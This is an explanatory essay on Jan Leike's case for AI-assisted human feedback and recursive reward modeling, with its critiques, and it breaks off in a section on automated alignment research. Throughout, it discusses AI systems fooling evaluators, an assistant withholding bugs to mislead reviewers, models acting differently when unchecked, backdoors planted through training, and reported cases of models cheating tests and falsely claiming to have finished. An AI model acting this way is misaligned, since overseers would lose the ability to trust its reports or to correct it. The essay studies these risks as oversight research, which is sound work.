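# Jan Leike's "Why I'm excited about AI-assisted human feedback"

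## The problem the post addresses: human feedback on tasks people cannot judge

Jan Leike published "Why I'm excited about AI-assisted human feedback" in March 2022 on his Substack newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, while he led alignment work at OpenAI. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The usual way to align a language model is to have people compare its outputs and then train it towards the ones they prefer. Leike argues that this method will not carry over directly to tasks that people cannot judge, and that AI should help people with the judging. He defends a version of this idea called recursive reward modeling (RRM), in which developers train assistants that help people evaluate a hard task, then repeat the step for harder tasks.

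Leike introduced the post as the first in a sequence on the alignment approach he was most excited about at the time. In the second post, he described the goal as an AI system that does alignment research about as well as human experts and that people can trust to do it. Such research is itself hard to check, so the second post depends on the first.

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed recursive reward modeling (RRM) in 2018, about three years before the post. It was still the focus of his work there when the Future of Life Institute interviewed him for *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He moved to OpenAI in early 2021. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, makes RRM the basis of OpenAI's main work on tasks that are hard to evaluate. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment"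 team under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Leike told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the team had a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, and four years to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. He left in May 2024 over disagreements about the priority of safety, according to Longterm Wiki, and went to lead alignment research at Anthropic, a rival developer.

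### Learning from comparisons

Leike starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, people compare several outputs for the same request and pick the one closest to what they wanted. Developers then train a separate reward model to predict those picks by giving each output a numerical score. Finally, the main model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

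A short formula ties the scores to the picks. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two outputs, A and B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that a person would pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible under this formula. The adjustment uses only those choices, so whether A really is better than B affects the scores only through what people noticed when they chose.

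The method works very well where people can notice what matters. People preferred InstructGPT, OpenAI's early family of models trained this way to follow instructions, to an ordinary language model 100 times its size. According to OpenAI, this training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Leike's December 2022 follow-up, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, gives the amounts as roughly 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, where an episode is one attempt by the main model that receives a score. He was struck that there were few enough episodes for people to have labeled every one by hand. Other developers also adopted the method, including Anthropic, which applied it to its language models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues,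 April 2022).

Leike's worry that RLHF "won't scale" is about what labelers are able to see, rather than a shortage of human labor. His own figures suggest that the shortage was mild, and money can mostly fix that kind of problem.

### The hard problem of alignment

Leike set out the problem more fully in a companion piece from the same month, *What is the alignment problem?* (2022). He writes that a working AI system needs both capability, meaning that it could do the intended task, and alignment, meaning that it does the task as well as it could. When a system fails, it can be hard to tell which one it lacks. His example is a customer service representative who does not answer a question. The representative may not know the answer, or the employer may have forbidden giving it, and the customer on the phone has no easy way to find out which.

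That example still assumes that the customer can see the failure. Leike is most interested in what he calls the "hard problem of alignment", which is how to align systems on tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) preferred to speak of supervising agents on hard tasks, where others speak of supervising an agent smarter than its supervisors. He regards the two as equivalent in some sense, since hard tasks need smart agents, but finds the first clearer. The first also fits how AI has developed, because systems have been far better than people at some things and worse at others. People can therefore have trouble evaluating one kind of work while still checking another kind easily.

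Leike argues against relying on RLHF for tasks people cannot judge. As AI improves, people apply it to harder tasks, but the range of tasks they understand does not grow with it. Past some point, their comparisons of model outputs no longer reflect what they want, and a model trained on those comparisons learns to produce whatever looks good to them.

To see how this happens in the formula, suppose a model writes two versions of a large program. Version A is tidy but has a security flaw that appears only under rare conditions, while version B is clumsier but correct. A reviewer who knew about the flaw would nearly always choose B. Reviewers who miss it judge by what they can see and choose A, say, 73 times in 100. The scores that best fit those choices put A a full point above B, so training pushes the main model towards programs like A. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only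 give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. If the two versions looked equally good, the reviewers would split evenly, the gap would be zero, and training would do nothing to remove the flaw.

Leike often puts the danger in stronger terms. In *What is the alignment problem?* he warns that the system might try to fool people in ways they would find hard to detect, and OpenAI wrote that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Both warnings may well be right, but the problem in the program example can arise without any intent to deceive, because training favors high scores and the scores come from people who missed something. Doubting that AI systems will scheme against their makers is therefore not enough to dismiss the basic argument. Deception would make the problem worse, since a system that looks for reviewers' blind spots will find more of them than one that finds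 them by accident.

### Where the two lines cross

Leike (2023) drew the argument as a diagram in a February talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. The horizontal axis shows task difficulty and the vertical axis shows AI progress. One line slopes upward because AI can do harder tasks as it progresses. A second line, marking the hardest tasks that humans can reliably evaluate, is vertical because that limit does not change with AI progress. Below the point where the lines cross, people can judge everything that AI can do. Above it, AI can attempt a widening range of tasks that people cannot reliably judge. Leike expects RLHF to start failing at about the crossing.

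In the talk, Leike again uses software as his example. If a language model writes an entire code base, people will struggle to evaluate it because it may contain many subtle bugs and people are not good at finding bugs. He cites all the buggy code already in use as evidence. If a second model points to a particular line and gives an input on which that line does the wrong thing, the reviewer only has to check that claim, which is far less work than searching the whole program. The second line on the diagram marks the limit of what people can evaluate alone, and Leike's proposal aims to move it.

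The diagram simplifies in at least two ways. One is that its single difficulty axis doesn't distinguish tasks that are hard to do from tasks that are hard to judge. When someone at the talk raised chess, Leike answered that it is an easy case because a judge only has to see who won, not understand the strategy. Tasks like that can become much harder to do without becoming harder to supervise. Supervision is difficult when a task has no such clear result, or when waiting for the result would take too long or be too risky.

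The vertical line is also a simplification, because the limit on what people can evaluate isn't fixed. Reviewers can take more time or call in specialists, and Leike has observed that people who run companies must constantly evaluate work in fields they don't know. The argument still holds as long as the limit moves more slowly than AI does, and extra time and specialists can move it only so far.

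How much they help depends on the amount of work as well as its difficulty. Speaking to Filan, Leike described AI systems doing alignment research on the scale of millions of virtual workers. He said that RLHF assumes humans understand in detail what the system is doing. At that scale, he said, nobody could look at all of the output, so people would miss important bugs. Even if an expert could judge each result, there would not be enough experts or time to judge them all.

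Nearly four years after the post, Leike still thought the point where people can no longer judge models' work lay in the future. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he wrote that current alignment work was "on easy mode" because people could still read and understand what models produced, and they relied on this to make training data, read transcripts and measure progress. Once that ends for many tasks, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that one cannot look at and does not fully trust. He called the hard problem unsolved. By his account, then, RLHF's successes until then had come mostly from tasks people could judge, so they are weak evidence of how well it will work on harder ones.

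### The argument as four premises

Leike calls the family of remedies scalable oversight, which he defined for Filan as a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help humans evaluate difficult tasks. These include recursive reward modeling, which he prefers, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

1. As AI takes on harder tasks, people without assistance will no longer be able to evaluate its work reliably.
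2. AI can help people evaluate that work, for example by pointing out flaws.
3. With such help, evaluating a piece of work remains easier than producing it.
4. People can therefore extend their supervision step by step, using assistants that they know how to supervise to judge tasks that they could not judge alone.

The criticism of RLHF depends on Premise 1. If the premise were false for alignment research, and unaided experts could reliably tell good proposals from bad ones, ordinary RLHF might be enough to train the AI researcher that Leike wants. He has called this unlikely but hasn't ruled it out.

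An assistant can be useful, as premise 2 requires, and still not satisfy premise 3. For example, it might double the share of a program's bugs that a reviewer finds, from one in ten to two in ten. Premise 2 would hold, but the reviewer would still miss most of the bugs. Premise 3 requires the person and the assistant together to keep an advantage over the system whose work they are judging, when that system is about as smart as the assistant. Leike says in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that recursive reward modeling depends on this advantage, and that the method can move on to harder tasks as long as the advantage lasts.

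The fourth premise requires something more, because people at each step rely on an assistant from the previous step and inherit any blind spots it has. OpenAI listed this among the limitations of its plan, saying that AI assistance in evaluation could scale up even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant.

Leike grants in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that recursive reward modeling will not scale indefinitely, but his plan does not need it to. The chain has to reach only far enough for people to supervise a large amount of alignment research, after which he hopes that AI systems doing that research will help find something better. An objection that applies only at the tenth step therefore does little damage to the plan, while one that applies at the first or second would defeat it.

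All four premises concern the training signal, meaning the scores that determine which behavior a model learns to repeat. Leike, Schulman and Wu acknowledged in OpenAI's plan that the hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to this signal, but argued that a good signal would still be necessary.

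## How recursive reward modeling works

Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed the method in 2018 for work that people cannot judge directly. Some work is too technical, such as machine code. A corporate network is too complex to take in, and the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem show up too late. As an algorithm, the method goes like this:

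1. Choose a task whose results people can judge unaided. Train an agent, A1, on it by reward modeling, as in RLHF.
2. Choose a harder task. People judge attempts at it with A1's help, and their judgments train the reward model for a second agent, A2.
3. Repeat. At step k, agent A(k−1) helps people judge the work of agent A(k).

In step 1, A1 learns to help people evaluate A2's work, not to do a small version of A2's task. It might summarize the work, supply missing information or solve a sub-problem assigned by the person. Developers therefore have to start with the hard task, work out what help its judges would need, and train the assistants that provide it before training the agent for the hard task. The method works only if each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps people judge. The steps are numbered partly for clarity, since Leike and colleagues thought it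 might make more sense in practice to train the agents together, and the agents may even be copies of one model.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Giving feedback takes a lot of work because someone would have to read a whole book to judge one attempt. So an assistant summarizes the plot, checks the spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop and assesses the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs covers one aspect of the book and takes far less writing than a novel. Most educated people could do them, so people can tell whether the assistant has done them well. Developers train the assistant on these jobs by reward modeling, and the user then judges the novel using its reports.

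The list of aspects has to be complete, because the reward won't discourage a plagiarized plot if nobody checks whether the plot is original. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose a way of dividing up the evaluation while another looked for missing aspects. In the 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Leike said that step was far in the future and that he expected human experts to divide up the evaluation by hand until then. He guessed that this would work for many tasks to a depth of "three, or five" levels, after which the experts would no longer know how to divide the evaluation.

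### A program reviewed at two levels

In the earlier example, version A of a large program is tidy but has a hidden security flaw, and version B is clumsier but correct. Unaided reviewers missed the flaw and chose A 73 times in 100.

Developers could start with three assistance tasks. In the first, a model explains in plain words what a single function does, and a programmer compares the explanation with the code. In the second, it writes a short test, giving an input and the output the function should return, and the programmer checks that output against the specification. In the third, it finds a bug and names the line and an input on which it goes wrong, which the programmer can trace by hand. Programmers can judge all three without help, so ordinary RLHF is enough to train the assistants. Leike called such tasks level one in his 2023 talk.

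Writing the whole program is a level-two task. The reviewer now reads the assistants' explanations of what each part is for, looks at the failing tests, and goes through the suspected bugs. Some of the reports will be false alarms, which the reviewer discards. The reviewer alone then weighs what remains and chooses between A and B. The reward model is trained on this choice just as it would be on an unaided one.

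Some illustrative numbers show what the help can do. Suppose the bug finder reports the security flaw in 80 reviews out of 100. Reviewers who see the report choose A only 5 times in 100, and the others still choose it 73 times in 100. The share of comparisons that A wins is then

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.186, or about 19 in 100.

The scores that best fit those choices put B about 1.5 points ahead, whereas unaided reviewers had put A one point ahead, so training now pushes the main model away from the flaw. On the same assumptions, the two versions would score equally if the bug finder reported the flaw in only about a third of reviews. An assistant can therefore miss the flaw in many reviews and still reverse the training signal, but a kind of flaw that it never reports earns as much reward as before.

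Nobody could review every program the main model writes during training. As Leike explained to the Future of Life Institute, developers would instead train one reward model to predict the verdict of the whole tree of people and assistants, and that model would supply the reward.

The scheme needs a third level when the evidence for a bug is hard to check. Leike's example is a bug that only a complicated test can demonstrate. A person may not be able to tell whether the test is sound, so judging it is a level-two task, with another assistant looking for mistakes in the test. The dependencies must never form a circle, or two assistants could end up validating each other without any human judgment. Every branch has to end in something a person can judge directly, which may not be possible in some subjects. Leike's example in 2019 was moral philosophy, where he did not know how to evaluate whether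 a book had made progress.

Leike and colleagues compared the levels to formulas in logic. Ordinary reward modeling resembles ∃x φ(x), meaning that some piece of work x passes the user's check φ. With one assistant, the formula becomes ∃x∀y φ(x, y). If y stands for an objection, the work must now pass the check whatever objection the assistant raises. Each further level adds another quantifier, alternating between "there is" and "for all". The comparison is loose, because the formula covers every possible objection, while a trained assistant raises only those it finds.

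### Methods that resemble it

Some of the confusion comes from the name "iterated amplification". Paul Christiano and colleagues gave this name in 2018 to a general scheme based on the idea that a person with AI assistants can do more than a person alone. The scheme trains a new model on what they do together, then repeats the process. Leike and colleagues counted recursive reward modeling as an instance of it. But most people, as Leike noted in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, use the name for a narrower version that trains by imitation. For example, to estimate how many pineapples there are in Denmark, an expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops store them. A model trained by imitation learns to ask such sub-questions and combine the answers as the expert would.

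Recursive reward modeling rewards results rather than copying an expert's steps, so the agent can find methods that no person could have demonstrated. Leike and colleagues granted that imitating expert reasoning aims at agents that are easier to interpret and trust, but they suspected that imitation might not be economically competitive. Leike has also complained, fairly, that critics often frame their objections around the imitation version, which makes little use of the fact that evaluating work is easier than producing it.

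*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from OpenAI, is harder to classify. A model summarized short passages of a book and then summarized the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers decided in advance how to divide the task and began training with the smallest pieces. They described the approach as a form of iterated amplification. They divided the summarizing itself, whereas the novelist agent writes its book whole and people divide only the judging. But the two ideas overlap, and OpenAI later cited the project as an example of assisted evaluation, since someone who has the chapter summaries can judge a summary of the book without reading the whole book.

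In debate, two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, and a person reads the transcript and picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, and the method assumes that telling the truth is easier for a model than lying. In recursive reward modeling, an assistant doesn't need an opponent, and people reward it for help they judge to be good. The two methods overlap, because an assistant that criticizes the main agent's work is close to taking part in a one-round debate.

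Feedback can also come from AI with no human judge. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares outputs against a written list of principles, and its judgments replace human comparisons in training. Recursive reward modeling keeps people as the judges at every level. Leike wanted machines to do all the cognitive labor of evaluation so that people could concentrate on expressing their preferences. The two methods become more alike at higher levels, though. Leike and colleagues expected people to do a smaller share of the evaluation with each step, and a reviewer who approves whatever the AI assistants recommend adds almost nothing to their judgment.

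Weak-to-strong generalization is the most distinct of these methods. It trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will perform better than those labels. In *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Ansh explains that scalable oversight makes the supervisor stronger, while weak-to-strong generalization tries to get better results from a weak one.

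Developers can use recursive reward modeling together with weak-to-strong generalization, and Leike listed several ways to do so in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023). The most direct is to collect human preferences with AI assistance, as in recursive reward modeling, and then use weak-to-strong techniques to train the strongest available model as the reward model. Developers could also use recursive reward modeling where they can, and rely on generalization where evaluating a task is no easier than doing it or where data is scarce. Or they could use one method to check the other. For example, they could train an agent with a weak-to-strong reward model, then see whether people with an AI assistant find problems in the agent's behavior.

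Leike was wary of relying on generalization alone. He wrote that it requires a "leap of faith" on tasks that nobody can check, and that a superhuman model would probably understand when its developers were taking one. He thought that would be a particularly natural moment for it to turn on them. His team had also not yet studied whether a reward model trained this way would remain reliable once an agent was optimizing against it.

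### How far the recursion has to reach

Leike's plan needs the chain to reach only as far as alignment research. According to his 2023 talk, level two would let people reject research with flaws they would recognize once an assistant pointed them out. Level three would let them reject more, because the refutation of a proposal could itself be research that people need help to judge. Leike agreed with an audience member that level two alone would help a lot. Some problems may be too hard for people to evaluate at any level, but he hoped that the research they can evaluate would produce a technique for those too.

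In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike measured the distance beyond human level in effective pretraining compute, a rough measure of how much computation went into a model's initial training, adjusted for gains in efficiency. His target was models less than about four orders of magnitude beyond human level, or up to about 10,000 times the effective compute. He thought this might correspond to two or three steps of recursion. He placed superintelligence more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level and left that to the automated researchers.

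Leike estimated that basic weak-to-strong generalization might supply one of the four orders of magnitude, and that the fact that evaluating work is easier than producing it might supply at least one or two more. That would leave one or two for scalable oversight or other techniques.

Leike's evidence came from InstructGPT, where his team observed a gap of about two to three orders of magnitude between the labelers' ability to demonstrate good answers to customers' requests and their ability to evaluate them. The labelers could usefully judge models trained with about 100 to 1,000 times the compute of models that matched their own writing. To cover four orders of magnitude in two or three steps, each step would need to gain between 1.3 and 2 orders, which is less than that gap. But the labelers were working alone on fairly ordinary requests, so the gap is little evidence of what an assisted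 step would gain on research.

Leike called the four orders "more of a rough educated guess", with sizeable error bars. He said the real distance might be longer because models have uneven skills. By the time a model beats human researchers at every relevant task, including those it is worst at, it will probably be far ahead of them at many others. Developers had no good way to even out these skills, so they might have to supervise a model well past the four-order mark before it could do the whole job.

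### When the assistant is wrong

Leike and colleagues said an important open question was whether an assistant's errors would accumulate from one level to the next or whether the process could correct itself, for instance by using several different assistants or training some to look for mistakes. If the errors stayed within bounds, one could argue by induction that the whole chain was aligned: the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent helps people train another. A year later Leike said his team had not done much work on the question.

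In the program example, missing a bug is more dangerous than reporting a false one. A reviewer who checks a false report loses some time and finds nothing, but when the assistant fails to report a bug, the reviewer has nothing to check. An assistant that wanted to mislead people would therefore do best to withhold the bugs it found.

Filan raised a subtler version with Leike in 2023. People might accidentally train an assistant to write criticisms that merely sound good, then use it to train a second assistant that is even better at sounding good. Every level would appear to be working. Leike called the concern valid and said researchers would have to measure the effect. As one test, he proposed deliberately training a model to be deceptive and seeing how much effort it takes to get that model past the oversight.

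Leike replies more fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, where he says people should judge each assistance task separately, then use that assistance to judge the task above it, and so on up. In the program example, someone would check a sample of the bug finder's reports directly, rather than assume they are good because the finished programs look good. Any verdict can then be traced back to human judgment. Leike also wants highly capable systems to have some chance of being supervised at all times, including after deployment.

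The same post argued against trusting a model on kinds of tasks where nobody has evaluated it, which Leike compared to flying blind. He accepted a milder form of generalization, in which people judge a random sample of the tasks a model does and a reward model evaluates the rest, as already happens in RLHF. He also argued that people should discard work that a model cannot justify. Suppose a program depends on a certain number being prime and the model offers no evidence that it is. The assistant can point out the missing evidence even if it cannot determine whether the number is prime, and the developers then throw the code away. They will sometimes discard good code, but Leike thought alignment research could tolerate that loss.

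This is a sensible response to honest error, but it doesn't resolve harder cases. Random checks are weak against rare failures. If, for example, an assistant hides a serious flaw in one review in 1,000 and people audit one review in 100, they will audit a review with a hidden flaw about once in every 100,000 reviews, and the auditor still has to notice the flaw. Above the first level, the auditor also needs assistants. If those are copies of the model being audited, as the 2018 proposal allows, they may well miss the same things.

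An assistant might also behave differently depending on whether people can check it. Leike described a system that understands the levels better than its supervisors do. It recognizes a level-four task during level-three training and concludes that it can do whatever it wants. Separate judgments protect people only on tasks they have correctly identified as ones they can check. Leike said in the same talk that he did not know how to identify those tasks, and he called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open part of the method.

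## Is evaluating work easier than producing it?

Leike's third premise, that evaluating a piece of work with AI help remains easier than producing it, has a strong and a weak version. He distinguished them in a 2022 discussion of his plan for an AI alignment researcher, in the LessWrong thread *A minimal viable product for alignment*. In the strong version, people without help can tell all the good alignment proposals from the bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. In the weak version, which his plan relies on, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment proposals than at writing them. Leike thought the strong version was probably false, though he wasn't sure it would be false for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

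The strong version allows for rejecting good proposals because that mistake does much less harm than accepting bad ones. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 proposals, of which 100 are good. Strict reviewers who accept 10 of the good proposals and none of the bad ones lose 90 good ideas, but developers can get more good ones by using more computation. Generous reviewers who accept 90 of the good proposals and only 1% of the 9,900 bad ones also let in 99 bad proposals, and can't tell which are which.

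The weak version is only a comparison, so it could be true even if evaluation is still not good enough. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, later tried to explain his disagreements with Paul Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess was that Christiano thinks verifying solutions is generally "easy" in some sense. One commenter objected that "easy" and "easier than generation" are completely different claims. Another argued that if people's survival depends on an AI system having a property that is hard to verify, they can't safely hand over the work of aligning the system, however easily they can verify everything else.

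### Leike's evidence for the premise

Leike's clearest cases, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, come from computer science. One is the problem of finding which of 100 statements to make true and which to make false so that a formula built from them is true. There are 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula of this kind. But anyone can check a given combination almost instantly by plugging it in. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that a large class of problems has this gap. Mathematical proofs can also be harder to find than to check. Leike's example of a fairly safe and useful AI system is a theorem prover whose proofs an ordinary program can check, so nobody has to trust the prover.

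The gap between evaluating and producing helps with showing that something exists, but not with showing that it doesn't. A combination of values that works proves that the formula can be true, but if no combination works, there may be no short way to show it. Similarly, one failing input proves that a program has a bug, but there may be no short way to show that a program has no security flaws or that a model will never act against its developers. Leike's formal examples therefore give more support to the assistant that looks for bugs than to the reviewer who must decide that none are left.

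Leike also mentions smartphones, which are much easier to compare than to build, and jobs, where companies spend far less time evaluating employees' work than employees spend doing it. He adds that when buyers can't evaluate a product, as with nutritional supplements, bad products often flood the market.

The case closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. When separate committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. He calls this an incredibly high rate, given that writing a paper takes roughly a hundred times more effort than reviewing it.

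The rate is less impressive than it sounds, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepts a quarter of the papers at random, the expected agreement is

0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625, or about 62%.

On that assumption, the real committees got about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They disagreed on 23% of papers, so each accepted 11.5% that the other rejected, and both accepted 13.5%. A paper that one committee accepted therefore had a 54% chance with the other, compared with 25% if the decisions were random. Reviewers clearly notice something in their 12 hours, but each committee rejected nearly half of what the other accepted, so they are far from never accepting a bad paper.

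Leike also cites 94% agreement on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. This figure is hard to interpret without more details. If it measures agreement about which papers deserve the rating, and only 3% of papers get it, committees choosing at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

Agreement between two committees also doesn't show that they're right, since both can make the same mistake. Reviewers can be so quick partly because they trust authors to have run the experiments they describe. Leike limits his conclusion to "the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS", and says his examples strongly suggest, but don't prove, that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it.

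### Leike's own exceptions

Some work is harder to check than to produce. Leike observes that people can write their own signature more easily than others can tell whether a signature is genuine. Cryptography depends on this difference. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very difficult to tell whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

A more worrying exception for his plan is work designed to fool the evaluator. Go programs that play far better than any person still lose to simple tricks that opponents have found. In alignment research, a malicious AI system could plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior triggered by a particular input) just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would read the training code and miss the flaw.

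Leike is also unsure how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. Reviewers usually find out what a program does by running it, but if it might break out of its test environment, they have to read it first. He thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a flaw someone has hidden in it. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can determine from the code of every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, so developers could avoid some of the difficulty by accepting only code written to be easy to check, though they would have to give up any programs the AI system can't write that way.

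### Proposals that only look good

Much of the 2022 thread is about whether AI-written proposals would be optimized to fool the evaluator even if nobody intended it. Wentworth argued that training a system to write proposals that look promising to reviewers also rewards it for fooling them. He was appealing to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. He said that recognizing a good idea is far easier than having one in mathematics, physics and computer science, but only slightly easier in fields that rest on complicated judgments. He put alignment somewhere in the middle.

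Wentworth thought the easy fields were easy because they had robust mathematical definitions of the things they studied. Alignment did not have such definitions yet. Christiano answered that people can recognize a robust definition much more easily than they can come up with one.

Another commenter in *A minimal viable product for alignment* illustrated the worry with numbers. If 2^200 possible texts would look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and 2^100 of them were correct, a system that picked a promising text at random would find a correct one about once in 10^30 tries. Longer review would help, but perhaps not enough. One guess in the thread was that 2^300 texts might be persuasive in a check during training, and 2^150 might still be persuasive if Christiano studied each one for five years. That would leave about a quadrillion persuasive texts for every correct one.

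Christiano replied that this counting argument also applies to people. If it were sound, almost everything that human researchers wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong, which he thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". He suggested imagining instead having to delegate the research to sociopaths. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short. But he expected good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer when the evaluation is long and equally well-informed critics are pointing out holes.

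The other side answered that people can trust the process they use to reach their own ideas, as well as the finished text. An AI system might think so differently from us that faking reasoning people can follow would be easier for it than reasoning that way.

The counting argument is weak as it stands, because its numbers are invented and no researcher, human or AI, picks texts at random. But training on reviewers' approval rewards persuasive proposals whether or not they are correct, whereas someone who wants to solve alignment looks for a correct proposal and then has to persuade others of it. One commenter suggested avoiding this problem by training AI systems only to imitate existing alignment research. Recursive reward modeling rewards results instead, so it depends more on good reviewers.

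Leike also argued that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, human researchers will also struggle to convince others that a good proposal is worth using. A commenter thought people were more likely to be convinced too easily, since they accept informal arguments too readily and the histories of philosophy and cryptography are full of arguments that looked good but had hidden flaws. The commenter also asked how people would know when it was safe to stop looking for flaws and turn the system on, even if they learned to keep looking.

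Christiano insisted that recognizing a good encryption method is still easier than designing one, and that the same goes for attacks on it. The commenter's counterexample was AES, a widely used encryption standard that nobody has proved secure. The commenter's rough guess was that people spent about ten times as much effort learning to recognize a good method, mostly by discovering attacks, as they then spent designing AES.

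This seems like the thread's best objection, because it changes what counts as the work of evaluation. An expert may check a design quickly, but only after the field has spent years learning what to check for. Alignment is a young field and has much of that work left to do. The AI assistants Leike proposes might speed it up, but at first the people judging them won't know what to look for either.

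### Work that comes without evidence

Even a reviewer who knows what to look for can be unable to judge an answer if the evidence isn't available. In research on debate, the "obfuscated arguments" problem concerns wrong answers that an honest debater would struggle to refute. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that some enormous number is prime. To refute this in the debate, the honest side has to find a divisor, which could take an impractical amount of computation.

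The honest side may still know that the claim is false, because there are quick tests that don't involve finding a divisor. If N is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. For N = 91 the remainder is 64, so we can tell that 91 isn't prime without finding that it equals 7 × 13. Leike replies that an assistant could explain how such tests work, and people could accept the result as evidence. This answers the prime number example, but he grants that other cases may have no test that anyone can explain.

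Those cases belong to a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows when they know too little to check its answers. Leike discusses a system that predicts biological processes in great detail but can't explain its predictions. If it designs a new drug, people can't tell whether the drug is safe, even with an equally capable assistant. They have to run human trials, which would miss side effects that take a very long time to appear. Leike accepts that recursive reward modeling wouldn't work well here unless there was enough safety margin to train on patient outcomes.

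Leike's general reply is that people should throw away work the system can't justify, as he said of code that depends on an unproven prime. They might then have to run much slower code or do the task themselves. Leike thinks this is acceptable in alignment research because an AI system that does research inside a laboratory doesn't have to compete with less careful products. He also hopes that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, will give more direct access to the information it has learned. In 2022 his team had trouble finding clear examples of the problem in its own models.

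The reply works when the evidence is visibly missing. It is much weaker when a system offers an argument that looks complete but has a hidden flaw, because then nobody knows to discard it. The reply also assumes that something else can replace the discarded work. A programmer can usually replace a fast program with a slower one, but if every available argument that a new model is safe depends on the same unsupported claim, the developers have to discard them all and can only decline to use the model.

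### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

These problems affect some kinds of alignment research more than others. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they judge experiments, predictions and mathematics, and they have a good record of doing so. For conceptual research, like that in philosophy, they mostly have to rely on thinking about it, and their record is much worse. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, and expects this to help people learn to evaluate conceptual research. It is less clear how much AI assistance can improve a person's ability to evaluate work. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how it would let average crowd workers evaluate new string theory.

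Progress since then has been on work that can be measured well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The human baseline was 28 people, each with at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure in question. According to the paper, its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

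*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses that harder research. It considers a plan, partly inspired by Leike's, in which AI systems do the research and each generation helps show that the next is safe. It warns that even if no system sabotages the work, the plan could produce a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, because the research includes many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear standards of success, and human judgment is systematically flawed on some of them.

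The main reason is close to Wentworth's objection. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. Training also needs many evaluations, so most have to be short or automatic, and Christiano had agreed in the 2022 thread that short evaluations are easy to fool. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, a system might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test to the model taking it. Current systems already misreport their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but Bowkis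 and colleagues expect this to get harder.

Errors can also creep in when people put the evidence together. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers were independent, the risk would fall to about 0.1%. But suppose they all rely on one assumption, which still has a 10% chance of being false, and that the papers tell us nothing if it is. The risk is then

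0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

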